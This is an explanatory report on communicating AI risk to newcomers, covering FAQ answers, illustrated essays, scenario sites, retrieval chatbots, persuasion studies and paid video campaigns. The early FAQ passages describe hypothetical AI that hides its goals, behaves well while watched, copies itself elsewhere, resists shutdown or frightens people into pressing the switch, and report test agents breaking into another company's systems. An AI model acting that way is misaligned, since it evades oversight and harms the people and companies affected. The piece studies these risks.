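Almost every newcomer thinks of this question, and about a third of the experts in Field's survey shared the doubt behind it. A 30-word answer could read:

> Companies can usually switch off today's AI. A more capable system with the wrong goal could hide that goal, or copy itself elsewhere, before anyone saw a reason to switch it off.

This is short enough to say aloud, and it starts by admitting what the questioner has right. The New York Times made the same concession when it told readers that people can turn off AI agents like any other program. But the short answer gives no reason why a system would have the wrong goal or try to hide it. A doubtful reader has to take that on trust. With 120 words there is room for a reason and an example:

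> Companies can usually switch off today's AI, because it runs on computers they control, but someone has to notice a problem first. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, and OpenAI found out only when that company told it. A more capable system might be harder to catch. Almost any goal is easier to reach if nobody switches you off, so a system with the wrong goal would have a reason to behave well while people were watching and to copy itself to other computers. It wouldn't need to hate anyone or fear death. Switching it off could also disrupt hospitals and banks that relied on it. Nobody knows how likely this is.

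This is the Hugging Face incident that horrified many of Engagious's participants. The details come from Singal's guide for ordinary readers, *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*. The incident makes the answer more concrete, but it supports only the claim that a company can fail to notice. The journalists in Formosa Deportiva's Q&A point out that the agents were following instructions to pass a test, so an answer that used the incident as proof that AI systems already hide goals of their own would be easy to attack. The example will also become outdated, and the answer still leaves things out. *Can't we just unplug it?* raises the question of who "we" are and how we would agree to do it, and nobody can centrally switch off a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

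The strongest objection is that engineers could solve the problem in advance, by building AI that doesn't mind. A third version takes this up:

> Couldn't companies train AI to accept being switched off? Perhaps, and some of today's chatbots may already accept it. It gets harder when a system works towards a goal. If it scores 100 points for finishing a job and none if someone switches it off, it has a reason to keep people away from the switch. If it also scores 100 points for being switched off, and expects to earn only 60 from the job, it has a reason to get someone to press the switch, perhaps by frightening them. Nobody has a reliable way to build a system that does its work and leaves the switch alone.

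Readers who know something about AI will trust this version more, because it answers the objection they would have made. It also has the biggest drawback, because it gives anyone who had never thought of the objection a new doubt and some arithmetic to follow. The arithmetic applies to an idealised agent that always picks the option with the highest expected score, which is the case *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* examines. Today's chatbots don't work like that, so a sceptic can fairly ask how much of the result applies to them.

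Readers who want more could turn to *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* on Astral Codex Ten by Scott Alexander, who also wrote a well-known FAQ on superintelligence. The post discusses a proposal to make AI unsure of what people want, so that it treats attempts to switch it off as a sign that it has made a mistake. The main objection is that such a system might stop deferring to people once it calculated that it had nothing left to learn from them.

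Published answers to the question take different approaches. Aguirre's *Couldn't we just turn AGI off* explains dependence in one sentence by comparing advanced AI to social media and the internet, which nobody can simply turn off. AISafety.info's *Why can't we just turn the AI off* explains well why self-preservation can follow from other goals, using the example of a parent who would resist a killer to protect a child, even without caring about their own life. But it begins by suggesting that an AI "might wish" to stay on, which invites the reply that software has no wishes, and it concedes only in its last footnote that some current models may accept correction. *If Anyone Builds It* starts with the practical difficulty that AI runs in corporate data centres and companies don't like shutting down a source of revenue.

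### How FAQs go wrong

Writers who have spent years in a field tend to answer each other's questions. AISafety.info has an answer on whether the importance of AI risk depends on "caring about transhumanist utopias" and another on Pascal's mugging, the idea that a tiny chance of an enormous loss isn't a good enough reason to act. Some people do ask these things, but none of the newcomers quoted above did. A mismatch between the headings and the words people type into the search box is a sign of this problem. Jargon makes it worse. The Straits Times' *A normie’s guide to understanding the global AI safety debate* says that terms such as "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the chance of catastrophe, make the debate increasingly hard to follow.

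In other FAQs, every answer supports the same side, and objections appear only in forms that are easy to rebut. One heading on the page from If Anyone Builds It reads "A smart AI escapes before you know there's an issue", which states a disputed claim as fact, though the book's title at least makes its position clear. Sceptics can be one-sided too. The reader who asked how AI could sustain itself without people was told to look to science fiction rather than the news, which doesn't answer the question.

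An FAQ can also easily hide disagreement behind a number. Paul Christiano, who helped invent one of the main methods for training chatbots, compared the chance of an AI takeover to a coin flip if companies build AI as fast as they can (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He made the comparison in a series of lectures, where he also said that any such number is a subjective opinion. An FAQ that repeats the coin flip without this caveat misleads people. Saying which step of the argument an expert rejects is more useful, since readers can then judge that step for themselves. AISafety.info promises to do this, but its appeal for money also promised a chatbot "that MIRI is happy with". MIRI's view is one of the most pessimistic in the field, so its approval would be a poor test of whether the chatbot represents everyone else's views.

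Examples go out of date faster than arguments. Future of Life Institute's *Could we switch off a dangerous AI?* supports its point about persuasion with OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024. Vox told readers in 2018 that general AI didn't exist yet and used Siri and IBM's Watson as examples of AI. A reader who notices an old example may wonder whether the rest is outdated too. Writers can reduce this risk by dating each example and keeping it separate from the argument, so that an editor can replace the example without rewriting the argument. AISafety.info did something similar when describing its scope. An older version of the page named ChatGPT as the kind of existing system it didn't cover, and the newer one just refers to systems that exist today.

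Finally, an accurate and up-to-date FAQ may still reach only people who already agree with it. In 2023 AISafety.info had about 15,000 unique visitors in 30 days, but Steven Kaas, who led the fellows, admitted that the team had done little to attract them beyond posting a few links. The team then soft-launched the site on two forums full of people who knew the argument. A video for Miles's much larger YouTube audience was supposed to follow once the answers were good enough. This order made sense because errors do less harm among friendly experts, but it also meant that most of the people who shaped the answers were not the newcomers they were written for. The team could learn more by finding out where visitors come from than by counting them, and more still by testing the answers on strangers.

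## Building interactive explainers and chatbots

An interactive explainer is a page or program whose content depends on what the reader clicks, sets or asks. A simple example is AISafety.info's question pages, where readers open only the answers they want. But readers whose doubts match none of the written questions get no reply. Other explainers try to make the argument easier to picture, or to answer whatever the reader types. They usually cost more to build or run than an FAQ, and can go wrong in ways an FAQ can't.

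### Illustrated essays

Nicky Case, who designs educational games and comics for the web, published *AI Safety for Fleshy Humans* in three parts between May 2024 and December 2025. Case made it with Hack Club, a worldwide community of teenage programmers. A cartoon robot catboy in a maid's outfit appears throughout. Readers can click phrases with a dotted underline to open longer explanations within the page, so beginners can get background that others can skip.

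Case also added flashcards, which readers who sign up see again at growing intervals, for example after one, two, four and eight days. Education research strongly supports this kind of practice, since people remember more when they test themselves than when they reread. But that research is about memory, and someone can remember every step of the argument for AI risk without knowing which step is weakest. A card with one right answer is also a poor way to teach a disputed claim.

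In the introduction, Case plays down extinction because it is very hard to convince people, especially policymakers, of something that has never happened. The examples are engineered pandemics, surveillance by dictators, and hackers who hold power stations or hospitals to ransom. These are a compromise between the two camps in the dispute over messages, because the harms are catastrophic but each has some precedent.

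The series also shows how quickly an explainer can become wrong. In May 2024, Case illustrated the limits of AI by asking for a picture of a yellow pyramid between a red sphere and a green cylinder, all on top of a blue cube. Three image generators got it wrong almost every time. By December 2025, ChatGPT drew it correctly on the first attempt. Case had planned to switch to a chessboard in its starting position, which AI still got wrong in July 2025, but by December AI could draw that too. Case kept the old example and added a dated note saying that it was no longer true. An FAQ editor could have fixed this by changing a sentence, but an essay that depends on pictures needs new ones, and sometimes a new point for them to illustrate.

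### Scenario sites

A scenario site tells one detailed story about the future. The best-known is AI 2027, published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that makes forecasts about AI. A dashboard beside the text updates its figures as the reader scrolls. Near the end, the reader chooses between a "Race" ending and a "Slowdown" ending.

A story like this is an answer to the newspaper reader who asked how AI would actually kill anyone. A commenter on the group's next scenario wrote that it finally explained how one event would lead to the next, which AI courses and predictions had never done.

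The group worked hard on accuracy. According to AI Futures Project's *About Us*, the writers drew on more than a dozen role-playing exercises, and hundreds of people reviewed the text. Scott Alexander rewrote it to make it more engaging. The group also offers $100 to anyone who finds an error and $2,500 for a good alternative scenario. An FAQ could offer similar error payments at little cost, which would give sceptics a reason to read closely.

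Readers may take a detailed story as a firm prediction and dismiss the whole argument when one of its dates passes without the predicted event. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, found that AI was progressing at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, based on the measures that could be quantified. In August 2026 the group raised this estimate to between 70% and 90%. Few newcomers who read the original story will see these corrections, because they are on the group's blog.

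Readers can also draw the wrong lesson. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* argues that only someone already very invested in AI safety would finish the story thinking that safety was the most important part. It quotes Vice President JD Vance, who was unsure about a pause because China might not pause as well. Much of the story is about a race with China, so a reader could reasonably conclude that America should hurry. The choice of endings doesn't settle this, and people who take the risk seriously disagree about the endings too. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* praises the scenario but considers only the Race ending realistic.

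AI Futures Project's second scenario, *AI 2040*, avoids some of this confusion by openly recommending a course of action. In the scenario, published in July 2026, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group also runs a four-hour exercise for 8 to 14 people, which starts after an American company has built a superhuman programmer and China has stolen it. Players decide what happens next, and most games end in superintelligence. Congressional staff, journalists and researchers from the leading AI companies have all played. The exercise is far more interactive than a website, but thirty games reach about 400 people at most.

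### Live demonstrations

AI Digest, a website from the charity Sage, tries to show readers what AI systems can do and let them draw their own conclusions. Its largest demonstration is the AI Village, where more than 15 AI agents share a group chat and pursue goals that the staff set, usually a new one each week. Each agent has its own computer and can browse the internet and send email. According to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*, the Village has run every weekday since 1 April 2025. It now runs for four hours a day and costs about $10,000 a month.

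The agents have raised $2,000 for charity, sold T-shirts and organised a park event that 23 people attended. At first, anyone watching could send them messages. Some viewers helped the agents when they got stuck, and others sent them on pointless errands. The staff closed the chat to viewers in August 2025. This made the Village less interactive but a better demonstration, because viewers could be fairly sure that the agents had made their own plans.

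The staff also now require the agents to get permission before contacting anyone who hasn't written to them first, because the agents often overestimated how much strangers would value hearing from them, or didn't consider it at all. This can teach newcomers something about alignment, since the agents bothered people without being told to, while pursuing goals that their makers thought harmless.

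But a demonstration of today's AI can reassure people as easily as it worries them. One agent forgot that it had a Twitter account and never posted again. Someone who sees that may doubt that AI could ever take over, although the argument is about more capable systems. Organisers also choose which moments to publicise, and a few funny or alarming ones can give a false impression. Sage has reduced this problem by giving researchers the full records. Its site also follows the news, and the updates on AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers* include a comparison between OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face incident and behaviour in the Village.

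### How a chatbot answers from a library

A chatbot can reply to an objection that no writer foresaw. AISafety.info's chatbot uses retrieval-augmented generation, which means the program looks up relevant passages in a library and gives them to a language model, which writes an answer from them. The team explains the steps in *AI Safety Chatbot*, and Lemoine, Lemoine and Lee give more details in *Introducing AlignmentSearch*. They built the chatbot's forerunner as students at McGill University, in response to a $5,000 bounty.

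The students started with a library of books, papers, newsletters and forum posts about alignment, and removed LessWrong posts that readers had voted below zero. They then cut the documents into passages of about 220 tokens (the words or pieces of words that language models process), or roughly 160 words. They labelled each passage with its author and title, so that a question about Paul Christiano's views would bring up passages he had written, even if his name didn't appear in the text.

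Next, another AI model turns each passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts about similar things get similar lists. Embedding the students' whole library cost about $50. When someone asks a question, the program turns it into a list too and looks for the passages whose lists are closest.

Suppose each list had only two numbers, one for how much a text is about switching AI off and one for how much it is about jobs. (Real lists are much longer, and the individual numbers rarely have such a clear meaning.) The question "Why not just switch it off?" might become (0.9, 0.1), a passage about off switches (0.8, 0.2) and a passage about unemployment (0.1, 0.9). A common measure of closeness, cosine similarity, treats each list as an arrow and compares their directions:

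similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) / (length of a × length of b)

This gives 0.99 for the passage about off switches and 0.22 for the one about unemployment, so the program picks the first.

Finally, the program sends the language model the chosen passages, the question and instructions on how to cite sources. AISafety.info's version also adjusts these instructions to one of three reader levels, but uses the same passages for each. The answer links to its sources, and one-sentence definitions appear when the reader points at common jargon. Below the answer, the chatbot suggests related questions that already have human-written answers.

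### Where errors enter

The library may be out of date or one-sided. The students' library stopped in June 2022, and a later user of AISafety.info's chatbot noticed that it was missing some newer sites. A library of alignment research is mostly written by people who think alignment matters. Someone who asks whether the whole subject is hype may get a summary of sceptics' views based on the writing of people who disagree with them, and this is a common reason for sceptics to stop reading.

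Cutting documents into passages can separate a claim from its caveat. If Christiano's comparison of AI takeover to a coin flip is in one passage and his caveats about it are in the next, the program may find only the comparison.

The search may also find the wrong passages. A high similarity score means that a passage is about the same thing as the question, not that it answers the question or that its claims are true. A passage arguing that an off switch would work could score just as well as one arguing that it wouldn't. Beginners are especially likely to get poor matches, because experts rarely write down the things that beginners ask about. When an early user asked the students' chatbot why people think AI is an existential risk, it mentioned self-improving AI that turns humans into paper clips but never explained why an AI would do that, and then moved on to the importance of technical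 safety research. The students planned to fix this partly by making the search favour AISafety.info's answers, which is sensible because people wrote them for beginners.

Even when given the right passages, the language model can misread them, combine them badly or make something up. AISafety.info's *How does the Stampy chatbot work?* warns that the chatbot sometimes invents things and advises readers to check the sources. This is good advice for a researcher, but a newcomer who came to the chatbot because the papers were too hard will struggle to check its answers against them.

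In a long conversation, the students' version could lose track of an objection the user had raised earlier. It kept only the user's last four questions and its own last answer, because the passages took up most of the space. Users could also trick it into talking nonsense, and it sometimes stopped working, once because someone had cancelled the access code for the language model.

The students thought their chatbot's answers were about as good as those of much stronger systems, but they reported no test. General chatbots have improved a great deal since then, and the Cyprus Mail columnist who wanted to know how AI could cause disaster went straight to ChatGPT. Much of the case for a specialised chatbot is now that its makers can choose and publish its source material.

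### Comparing the formats

None of the three formats is best at everything. Apart from the costs, the entries below are mostly judgements from the examples above.

| | FAQ | Interactive explainer | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to build and maintain | Moderate. AISafety.info received about $100,000 for writing, and editors must keep hundreds of answers correct | Often high. It needs designers and programmers as well as writers, and the AI Village costs about $10,000 a month | Low to start, but every answer costs money and the library needs updating |
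| Control over accuracy | High. An editor can check every sentence | High for essays and stories, low for live demonstrations | Low. Nobody checks an answer before the reader sees it |
| Depth reached | Depends on which answers the reader opens | High for people who finish | Depends on how good the reader's questions are |
| Fit to the reader's own objection | Good if a writer foresaw it | Poor, because most readers see much the same thing | Best, if the library covers it |
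| Ease of measuring | Good. Everyone reads the same text, so testers can compare versions | Harder, because readers take different routes and many leave early | Logs record every question, but each reader gets a different answer |
| Risk of manipulation | Low. Critics can read every word | Moderate. A vivid story can make one future seem inevitable | Highest. The conversation is private and the makers can tune it to persuade |

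A project with little money should probably write the FAQ first. The answers are useful on their own and can later become the best part of a chatbot's library. The chatbot's logs also help improve the FAQ, because they record what people ask in their own words. Using the logs takes some planning, though. Some users of AISafety.info's chatbot typed complaints into the chat, but the team had no process for finding them in the logs.

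### Conversation against static text

The best evidence that interaction adds something comes from experiments on persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults. People rated their agreement with statements about British politics before and after talking to an AI model that tried to persuade them. In two of the experiments, some people instead read a 200-word, AI-written persuasive message. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

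Conversations changed opinions more than the messages did, by 2.94 percentage points (41%) with OpenAI's GPT-4o and 3.60 points (52%) with GPT-4.5. These figures imply that the messages moved people by about 7 points and the conversations by just over 10. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of GPT-4o's conversations remained.

This is a real advantage, but the comparison somewhat favored the conversations. They lasted nine minutes on average, while most people can read 200 words in about one. Some of the extra persuasion may have come from the extra time and information. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was most persuasive when they told it to give plenty of facts and evidence, and that each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. A longer FAQ answer might therefore narrow the gap, if people read it.

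Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, looked more closely at why conversations work. Earlier experiments had found that a short conversation with AI could weaken belief in conspiracy theories, with effects of 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations, which are very large for a single exchange. In this study, American adults described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. An AI model summarised the theory in a sentence, and participants rated their confidence in the theory from 0 to 100 before and after the model argued against it.

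The researchers then changed one part of the treatment at a time. The effect persisted when they halved the length of the AI's replies, presented the exchange as a debate or told the AI to inform rather than persuade. It fell substantially only when they told the AI to persuade without facts or arguments. In the second experiment, 336 people had the full conversation, 364 received a single message that replied to their own reasons, and 203 talked to the AI about something unrelated. The effect also persisted with the single message, so the back-and-forth wasn't essential.

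The two studies can be reconciled because they used different written messages. Costello and colleagues' message responded to what the reader had just said, while Hackenburg and colleagues' was a general argument. This suggests that replying to a person's reasons matters more than chatting with them. But when Hackenburg and colleagues gave the AI information about the person before the conversation, the effect grew by less than half a point on average. Perhaps people were already raising their objections as they talked, so the AI learned little from the extra information. Or perhaps the conversations worked mainly because they contained more facts. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

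If chatbots work because they reply to the reader's own reasons, a good branching FAQ should provide much of the same benefit for the doubts its writers foresaw. Costello and colleagues think people might persuade as well as AI if they could supply comparable evidence. An FAQ writer can supply that evidence for the 50 most common objections and has time to check each answer, though no writer could cover every objection.

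These results may not carry over to AI risk. Many conspiracy theories are plainly false, so the facts mostly count against them, whereas experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. People in the conspiracy experiments were also giving up a belief, while most newcomers to AI risk would be acquiring one. The participants were paid, unlike website visitors, and Costello and colleagues excluded people who used phones. The AI Futures Project likewise advises people to read AI 2040 on a normal computer. If an audience mostly uses phones, it makes sense to check that an explainer works on them before testing whether it persuades.

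A chatbot can also change people's beliefs without teaching them to think about the subject. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that talking to AI made people believe less misinformation but gave them no lasting skill at telling true claims from false ones. A chatbot about AI risk could similarly leave users more worried but no better at judging the next argument they hear, for or against.

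None of these experiments compared an FAQ with an interactive explainer, and none was designed to teach people about AI risk. A direct trial would randomly assign newcomers to an FAQ, an explainer or a chatbot, with the same arguments and about the same length of time in all three. *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025) has a useful design. People either read paragraphs or had a live discussion on Telegram, a messaging app, and the arguments came from either a human or a bot. Each of the four groups had only 50 people, probably too few to detect a difference as small as the one Hackenburg and colleagues found. A trial on AI risk should also ask people to restate the argument and its weakest step, because the persuasion experiments measured only whether people moved in the intended direction.

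### Using persuasive AI to warn about AI

Many people who worry about advanced AI worry that it will manipulate people, so an organisation that uses AI to change people's minds about AI risk can look hypocritical. The evidence gives critics good reason for concern. The experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) matched people with either an AI or a human persuader without telling them which, and the AI was more persuasive than even the experts. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims that AI models made while persuading people, and found that the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. An organisation that tunes its chatbot to worry as many people as possible should therefore expect it to make more false claims.

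Outreach groups can reply that a chatbot's makers can tell it to explain the argument and the main objections, and leave the conclusion to the user. In the conspiracy experiments, telling the AI to inform rather than persuade didn't substantially weaken its effect, so an honest approach may work almost as well when the evidence is good. Using AI to explain a danger of AI is no more hypocritical than printing a book about the dangers of the press. But users need to know what they are talking to, who made it and what its makers want.

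Warning people about AI persuasion can make a chatbot less persuasive. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had 3,208 Americans talk about politics with an AI that argued for one side. Some first read a short warning that people can instruct AI to persuade, and that it may present information selectively. The warning cut the change in their opinions by 48%, without significantly reducing their trust in AI in general. Telling people which side the AI would take made no further significant difference.

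Costello and colleagues found no such loss when they told people that the AI would try to change their minds about a conspiracy theory. The difference may be that the political questions had reasonable arguments on both sides, as Orchinik and Rand point out, while a conspiracy theory could be countered mostly with facts. A chatbot about AI risk has to handle both kinds of question. People can check the evidence on whether an AI system has ever resisted shutdown, but whether governments should ban superintelligence also depends on how much risk people will accept and what they would give up to avoid it.

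Outreach groups should show the warning anyway, even if it halves the effect on the contested questions. People who were persuaded only because they didn't realise the chatbot was arguing for one side may change their minds back when they find out, and will have good reason to distrust whoever built it. The makers could also publish the chatbot's instructions and library, include the best work by sceptics, and ask some of those sceptics to try it before release.

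## Reaching large audiences

Few newcomers look for an explanation of AI risk, so most will come across one only in something they already watch or read. Since 2025, organisations that want larger audiences than a site like AISafety.info can attract have paid established video creators, trained new ones, bought advertising, and backed films and songs. Some funders have also begun to ask how much each method achieves per dollar, and the answer depends heavily on what they count.

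### Own channels and paid creators

An organisation controls every word on its own channel, but it may reach very few people there. In April 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the videos on ControlAI's YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026 had a total of just over 8,000 views. One video that the group paid to make with an established creator had 1.6 million. ControlAI also sponsored an episode of SciShow, the science channel of the YouTube star Hank Green, which had 1.8 million. Most of those viewers had presumably come for the science or the presenter, so they were more likely than people who search for ControlAI to be newcomers.

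ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, argues that the public now gets much of its information from creators. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Miotti, 2026) reports that ControlAI made 14 videos with creators between December 2024 and January 2026. These creators have more than 20 million subscribers in total.

These figures count views but not fees, so they can't show that paid videos are better value. For a rough idea of fees, Obsolete, a publication that covers the AI industry, reports that marketing agencies offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for one TikTok video. The agencies were working for Build American AI, a pro-industry group that wanted to present China's technology as a threat. The Future of Life Institute's programme for creators planned to spend $100,000 a month, which would pay for 20 videos at that price. The programme started in 2025 and had funded 30 projects by April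 2026.

The audience also stays with the creator. To reach the same people again, ControlAI has to persuade them to leave YouTube and sign up. Its mailing list has more than 200,000 people, about a quarter of them in Britain, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*

### Training creators

Some groups train creators who will keep making videos, instead of paying for individual videos. Jeffrey Ladish gave his advice about avoiding jargon to creators who were finishing the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in the San Francisco Bay Area. It took about a dozen experienced creators, including former climate activists and someone who used to post about books. The programme required 60% of their posts during the fellowship to be about AI's effects on society, which could mean jobs as well as extinction. Janet Oganah, one of the fellows, mostly covers work. About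 70% of her TikTok audience are women, and many live in East Africa or belong to the African diaspora. She told The Philadelphia Inquirer that her audience might not otherwise hear anything from this part of the AI world.

Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* describes a much looser programme in July 2026, in which nearly 60 creators, many of them beginners, lived rent-free for a month at Lighthaven, a conference centre in Berkeley. MIRI paid part of the cost. Each fellow had to post a video of at least 15 seconds every day or leave the house. If everyone had lasted the month, they would have made about 1,800 videos.

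The organisers kept telling the fellows they didn't have to post about AI at all. Ronny Fernandez, who started the programme with the writer Aella, thought a fellowship like this becomes an indoctrination camp by accident unless its organisers try hard to prevent it. The organisers also hoped that a few fellows would become famous and still take their calls years later. One fellow, Tyler Alterman, supported this slower approach because he thought a star like Ariana Grande would alienate many of her fans if she suddenly took up AI risk.

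This makes the programme very hard to judge, because a funder can count the videos, but the organisers care at least as much about friendships with people who may never become famous. Frame, with its 60% rule, at least has an output that someone could check.

### Advertising, films and books

Advertisers choose their own words and can reach as many people as their budget allows. The Future of Life Institute chose to leave extinction out of its $8 million ad campaign, broadly in line with the results of the message tests. Combs reports that the campaign's endorsers included Megan Garcia, who had sued Google and the chatbot company Character.ai over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer.

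Build American AI's advertising gives some idea of what such money buys. Transformer's *How to buy an AI 'grassroots' movement* found that by March 2026 the group had spent $500,000 to $600,000 on ads that got 10 to 12 million views, or about five cents a view. The ads asked people to help America beat China by leaving their contact details, and the group then claimed more than 500,000 supporters, about one for each dollar spent on the ads. Brad Carson, who co-leads an opposing group, called the list "vaporware". Signing takes a few seconds, so a long list of names is weak evidence that many people care, and the same is true of petitions for AI safety.

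Films can hold people's attention for longer. The trailer for *The AI Doc*, a documentary about the threat from superhuman AI, had 5.8 million views on YouTube by April 2026, but a trailer is too short to make the argument, and its views don't show how many people went on to watch the film. *Writing Doom*, a 27-minute drama by Suzy Shepherd, turns the older arguments of Bostrom and Yudkowsky into a story. It reached 500,000 views on a budget that *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (2025) puts below $20,000.

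Books reach people partly through talk about them. In Clearer Thinking's *AI Safety and Solutions* (2021), a podcast interview, Rob Miles pointed out that people often say they got an idea from a book when they got it from a video or blog post about the book, because the book sounds more impressive. This leads people to underrate videos, which was one of Miles's reasons for making them. The host, Spencer Greenberg, knew a successful author who thought that most buyers read only a little of his books and mainly wanted something to discuss. If so, much of the effect of a book like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* may come from the interviews and reviews it prompts.

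### Team Human

In October 2026 the Center for AI Safety backed Team Human, a campaign that combined several of these methods. It launched on 3 October with more than 60 creators, according to the center's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. Many of them made videos asking their followers to sign a statement that AI is "moving faster than our ability to control it" and that governments should agree on a global slowdown. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* proposes tracking specialised AI chips as governments track the ingredients of nuclear weapons, with an international watchdog like the one that inspects nuclear sites. The center promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels.

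The campaign's total of more than 300 million subscribers adds together its creators' subscriber counts, so anyone who subscribes to both the engineer Mark Rober and the science channel Kurzgesagt is counted twice. Rober's 83.1 million subscribers make up more than a quarter of the total. Diario TI's *Team Human reúne a creadores de YouTube para pedir límites* (2026) points out that the total is not a count of people or signatures.

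The creators also signed for different reasons. The channel Joseph's Machines cited the Hugging Face incident, Lindsay Nikole wanted to protect the environment, and Jenny Hoyos wanted to fight misinformation. A slowdown might please all three. But as with the campaigns against data centres, some supporters may settle for less, such as a law on labelling deepfakes.

Around the same time, the Center for AI Safety co-hosted a retreat for actors and media executives and ran a songwriting contest with $25,000 in prizes. The winner was a folk song about what people lose when machines make art. A co-founder of the organization that partnered with the center on the contest said that an audience who had never read a safety report understood "exactly what's at stake" when they heard the songs. The songs may well have moved them, but it would take a questionnaire to find out whether they understood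 the argument.

### A price for attention

View counts don't allow a fair comparison between a 15-second clip and a half-hour film. In September 2025 Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen proposed a common measure. Chen works at Manifund, a funding platform that has paid for some of the videos they assessed. In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Abramovitch complains that AI safety funders, unlike global health charities, rarely calculate what their money achieves.

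The measure starts with the viewer-minute, which is one minute of one person watching. If 90,000 people start a ten-minute video and watch a third of it on average, that makes 300,000 viewer-minutes. Abramovitch then multiplies by three weights:

quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × length × share watched × audience quality × fidelity × agreement with the message

Dividing the result by the cost in dollars gives the score.

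Audience quality is 1 for a person picked at random from the whole world, and higher for people with more influence or at a turning point in their careers. An audience of only the American president might count for a billion. Fidelity measures how well a video conveys an important point, compared with an average video by Miles, which scores 1. A video scores 0.5 if a funder would swap two minutes of it for one minute of an average Miles video. Agreement runs from −1 to 1 and depends on what the funder wants. For a funder who most wants viewers to change careers and values a call to pause AI half as much, a video calling for a pause scores 0.5. A video that urges companies to build AI as fast as possible might score −1.

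For Miles's own channel, Abramovitch estimated 31.6 million viewer-minutes. Miles had received about $300,000 over three years from the Long-Term Future Fund, so Abramovitch assumed $100,000 a year for ten years, or $1 million. That gives 31.6 viewer-minutes per dollar. Multiplying by a total quality weight of 12 gives a score of about 380. Most good channels scored between 150 and 300.

Miles's high score comes almost entirely from the weight. Abramovitch asked about 50 people to name AI safety YouTubers, and nearly all mentioned Miles first. A few said they worked in the field partly because of his videos. But Abramovitch met most of the 50 at social events and a shared workspace in San Francisco, where interest in AI is unusually common. Asking them is a good way to find out who influenced insiders, but it misses everyone who watched a video and forgot about it.

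Even the estimates of viewing time and cost were uncertain. Abramovitch first estimated that the TikTok clips of The Inside View, a channel about AI safety, got 18 viewer-minutes per dollar before weighting for quality. The channel's creator replied that the estimate of minutes was too low by a factor of ten and that the clips had cost $8,000, not $24,000. These corrections raised the figure to 389. Abramovitch then argued that weeks of unpaid work should also count, which raised the cost to $26,000. With that cost and a fuller count of 4.15 million viewer-minutes, the figure was 160. Abramovitch had given the clips a quality weight of 0.1 and the creator had given them 1, so the final score is either 16 or 160.

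The same creator found that the 17 million views listed for the Future of Life Institute's podcast were for its whole channel, and that the podcast had about 1 million. Viewers may also watch only about 12% of a podcast, not the 33% that Abramovitch assumed. The animation channel Rational Animations spent $4.4 million, about a quarter more than the first estimate. Few creators publish their costs, and Abramovitch publicly asked for corrections to his figures.

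He also subtracts advertising and sponsorship income from the cost. The podcast Cognitive Revolution cost an estimated $750,000 over two years and earned $500,000, so he counts only $250,000. A channel that broke even would have an infinite score, whatever its quality. That may be reasonable for a donor, who would pay nothing, but the score is a poor measure of how much the videos teach.

### Compared with advertising

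For comparison, Abramovitch calculated that YouTube charges about three cents to show someone 15 seconds of an advertisement, or about eight viewer-minutes per dollar. A 30-second Super Bowl advertisement costs $8 million and reaches 120 million people, which is about the same rate. Paying people the world's average hourly wage to watch would buy ten minutes per dollar.

According to 80,000 Hours' *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (2025), the first video, about the AI 2027 scenario, had 8.9 million views and about 1.4 million hours of viewing. It cost 11 cents per hour watched, including staff time. The second, about an AI disaster that had already happened, had 2.7 million views and cost 39 cents per hour watched.

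| What the money bought | Approximate cost | Viewer-minutes | Per dollar, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours' AI 2027 video | $154,000 | 84 million | 545 |
| *Writing Doom*, if viewers watched a third | Up to $20,000 | 4.5 million | 225 or more |
| The Inside View's TikTok clips | $26,000 | 4.15 million | 160 |
| 80,000 Hours' second video | $163,000 | 25 million | 154 |
| Miles's channel over ten years | $1 million | 31.6 million | 32 |
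| Super Bowl advertisement | $8 million | 60 million | 8 |
| YouTube advertising | Any | Depends on spending | 8 |

At this price, the Future of Life Institute's whole $8 million would have bought about 64 million viewer-minutes of YouTube ads. The AI 2027 video got 84 million viewer-minutes for about a fiftieth of that amount.

The top rows of the table are hits, which makes advertising look like a waste by comparison. 80,000 Hours had expected its first video to get between 15,000 and 50,000 views. Even at 50,000 views of the same average length, it would have produced about three viewer-minutes per dollar, less than half of what advertising buys. A funder of the next video is paying for a chance of another hit, whereas an advertiser knows roughly what it will get. Abramovitch similarly notes that his scores are averages of past spending, while a funder needs to know what the next dollar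 will do.

People who choose to watch a video about AI risk are more likely to pay attention than people who are shown it as an advertisement, but they are also more likely to know about the subject already. Many of those who see the advertisement are the newcomers whom outreach is supposed to reach. Which audience is better depends on whether the aim is to recruit researchers or inform voters, so no single audience weight suits both aims.

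### Watching, learning and acting

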